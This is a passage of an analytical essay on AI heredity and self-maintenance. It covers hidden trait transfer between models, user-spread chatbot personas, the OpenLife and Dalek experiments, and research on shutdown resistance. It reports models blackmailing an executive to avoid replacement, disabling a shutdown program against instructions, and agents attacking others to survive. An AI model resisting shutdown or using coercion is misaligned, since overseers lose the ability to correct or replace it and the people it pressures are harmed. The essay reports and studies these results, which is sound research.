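A model with a single weight shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose that loving owls has raised the teacher's weight by d, and that raising this weight by 1 changes the model's answer to some unrelated question by s. The teacher's answer then differs from the student's by s × d. Training the student to match that answer by gradient descent moves its weight by:

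change in the student's weight = step size × s × (s × d) = step size × s² × d

Since s² can't be negative, the student's weight moves in the same direction as the teacher's did, whatever the question was about. If d is 0.1, s is 2 and the step size is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.04. A student with a different starting point could have an s of the opposite sign, and the same answer could then push its weight the other way. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this result for models with many weights, but only for a single small step of training.

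This is a real but limited form of heredity. People ran the teacher, collected the numbers and trained the student. If a company starts its next model from new random weights, traits should mostly stop passing through this hidden route, and the new model would have to pick them up from the meaning of the old model's text.

### Personas that users pass on

Text can also affect a model that isn't training on it. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025) describes personas that appeared from the spring of 2025 in long conversations with chatbots, mostly OpenAI's GPT-4o. They often talked about spirals, awakening and the rights of AIs. Some users posted text the personas had written and encouraged others to paste it into their own chatbots. Some of these texts were meant to bring back a particular persona, and others to produce a similar one.

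If pasting the text works, the personas multiply as limericks do, because people copy them. But the evidence is weak. Lopez collected public posts, so she couldn't tell how often people pasted the text and nothing happened. She also couldn't always tell what a model had written from what a user had added or asked for. People who post about such conversations are also unlikely to be typical users.

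A deeper problem is that the personas may resemble one another without heredity, as salt crystals do, because the same model tends to produce similar personas. In 2025, Anthropic let pairs of copies of Claude Opus 4 talk freely and found that they usually drifted toward gratitude and spiritual themes, though no one had pasted in a persona's text. GPT-4o may have had similar tendencies. To test for heredity, researchers could give the same model texts from two quite different personas and check whether each resulting persona resembled its own source more than the other. They would also need conversations with no pasted text for comparison.

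### Building the next model

AI systems also help to build their successors. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it does most of it under human supervision. AISI's leaders repeated the figure in a letter to the British prime minister on 30 November. According to Inc. Russia, they added that AI contributed substantially to more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research, but that the company had not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

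Anthropic produced these figures itself and used its own models to rate the work, and nobody outside the company has confirmed them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also gives a figure that is easier to count. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. But one decision about how to train the next model may affect it more than a large amount of routine code.

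AISI's *Technical primer* explains that AI agents write code, repair research systems and run experiments, and in some projects propose and test ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AISI uses "recursive self-improvement" for the further stage at which AI develops more capable AI without human intervention.

Even a model that did all the work of building its successor might not be its parent in the sense that matters for heredity. Claude could help to build a model with quite different traits, just as a beaver builds a dam that does not resemble it. Successive versions of Claude have a lot in common, but this may be because the same company chose the data and decided how the model should behave. The figure of 26 per cent measures Claude's share of the work, not its influence on the next model's traits.

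### Six agents on an allowance

A system can be copied or replaced without looking after itself. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to build language-model agents that look after themselves. They ran six agents for about twelve weeks, using models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The agents had internet access and no assigned task, and each model call cost money. An agent that ran out of money counted as dead.

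A language model retains no memory between calls, so each agent kept a store of memories and some files describing who it was and how it should act. The system loaded these files each time the agent started running, and the agent could rewrite them. Files like these are the most obvious place for the self-sustaining habits that Barandiaran and Almendros had in mind. During the first weeks, the agents' self-directed writing became more distinct from one agent to another, but their conversations with each other did not. This is consistent with the agents developing habits, but it doesn't show that the habits sustained one another.

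One agent at first woke every five minutes and spent most of its daily budget on waking and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it. Another agent ran a command using a key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it. After this and other mistakes, the agents began to record how far they trusted each contact. The agents also designed a procedure for moving an encrypted copy of an agent once the others agreed that its host computer was dead.

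The agents began with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to continue without more money. From 9 May, the researchers gave them an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, an agent called sami sold a stranger a book of its essays for $5, a third of one day's allowance. This was the first money any of the agents had earned by itself.

Masumori and colleagues also created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and added features the agents asked for. They attribute some of the need for this help to an internet built for humans, where phone checks and similar barriers keep agents out. But they add that the models were much worse at finding problems worth solving for their own survival than at solving problems someone gave them.

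It is also hard to tell how much the agents' efforts to continue came from the agents themselves. The software's standard instructions included a clause against pursuing self-preservation, replication or power. In late April, the researchers removed this clause and described the agents as "artificial life, living in the real world". The share of the agents' messages sent without a recent prompt from anyone then rose steeply. The researchers also made other changes, and acknowledge that they can't separate the effects.

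Running out of money isn't much like dying, either. The agent's files would still exist, so it could presumably carry on if someone topped up its account, whereas food can't revive an animal that has starved to death.

### A machine that replaces its own parts

Xie's *Dalek*, a single-author preprint, concentrates on building and repairing parts. It follows von Neumann's plan for a self-reproducing machine. The parts are programs that exchange messages, and the description is text. A language model serves as the payload and, unlike von Neumann's payload, can write new parts.

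In the simplest experiment, Xie asked the machine to write a word in a file and read it back. The machine had no part that could handle files, so the model wrote one. The first two versions failed their tests, but the third passed. The machine installed this part and used it to complete the task. Its offspring inherited an exact copy of the part but not the file. In an earlier attempt, the model had written a part that could do only this task, and hadn't used it. Xie changed the model's instructions before trying again.

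He then removed the part that controls reproduction. When he asked the machine for offspring, nothing happened. He sent a specification of what the missing part should do, but not its old code, and the model wrote a replacement. The machine then produced an offspring with the same replacement part, and the offspring used it to produce another. The whole process took about four minutes.

In a third experiment, recovery depended on Xie's diagnosis. He killed one of three machines that were checking on one another. A neighbour detected the failure, but a formatting error in its rescue command kept it from restarting the dead machine. Xie found the fault and described it to the neighbour's model, which rewrote the faulty part in about seventy seconds. The neighbour then restarted the dead machine.

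A simpler repair is better evidence of self-maintenance. Xie stopped a machine, deleted its record of one group of parts and started it again. The machine compared its remaining parts with its description and rebuilt the missing ones without a new specification from him. The standard for the repair therefore came from inside the machine, although it couldn't have restarted itself. It also can't repair some kinds of damage. For example, a message that crashes the machine can stay in its records, arrive again after each restart and crash it again.

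Xie ran each experiment with a live model only once, so the results show that these repairs are possible but not how often they would work. The description contains instructions for contacting a language model that runs elsewhere, but not the model's weights, so the offspring inherit a way to reach the model and not the model itself.

| | What the system did | What others supplied |
|---|---|---|
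| OpenLife | Kept and rewrote its memories, set its waking times, chose its activities and earned $5 | The models, computers, accounts, allowance and many repairs |
| Dalek | Wrote, tested and installed parts, rebuilt missing ones and produced offspring | The remote model, a running computer, tasks, most diagnoses and restarts |

### Acting against shutdown

A system can try to avoid being switched off even if it does nothing to maintain itself. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) had 16 models handle email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96 per cent of runs. Some models resorted to blackmail under the threat of replacement alone, when the company's goals didn't conflict with their own.

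The researchers had designed these scenarios to leave few other options, and some models may have recognised a test. Claude used blackmail in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that it believed the situation was real, compared with 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that it thought it was being tested. This suggests that the behaviour wasn't just play-acting, but a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to why it acts.

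In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Palisade gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut them down. Some models disabled the shutdown program and carried on, even when instructed not to interfere. In some conditions, a model did this in up to 97 per cent of runs.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, proposed that the models were confused about which instruction took priority, since Palisade had told them both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested. Confusion is therefore a strong explanation for those models, but it is less convincing as a general one because Palisade later tried clearer instructions on more models and some still resisted.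 Resistance also became more likely when Palisade told the models that they would never run again.

Even persistent resistance to shutdown needn't mean that a model values its existence, since survival may only be a means to finishing its task. A better test is whether it gives up the task to survive. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested this in a simulated world where agents needed energy to live. All the agents obeyed an instruction to fetch treasure when the route was safe, but compliance fell to 33 per cent in some models when the route crossed a deadly area. When food was very scarce, some agents attacked others to get energy.

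These agents weren't trying to survive in order to get the treasure. But they may have been following the pattern of human stories, whose characters usually try not to die. The OpenLife agents had real budgets and no rule against self-preservation, but by mid-June 2026 Masumori and colleagues had not seen them seize resources or try to escape their restrictions. The researchers caution that they were monitoring the agents closely and could stop any of them.

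### What people and data centres still do

People still choose which models to train and which to keep running. They set research priorities, approve spending, open accounts and notice many failures that an agent misses. Data centres store the weights of the largest models and supply their chips, electricity and cooling. Other companies make the chips. Agents can already do some of the office work, such as buying computing time, at least in simplified tests. None of the systems described here made or repaired any of the hardware it ran on.

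On the closure account, a system can rely on others and still maintain itself, as long as its parts also help to maintain one another. A commercial AI system already helps to maintain its data centre in a limited sense, because customers pay for its work and the company spends some of the money on servers. A coffee machine in a busy café helps to maintain itself in the same limited sense, because coffee sales pay for its repairs. In both cases, people decide whether to spend the money on repairs, a replacement or something else.
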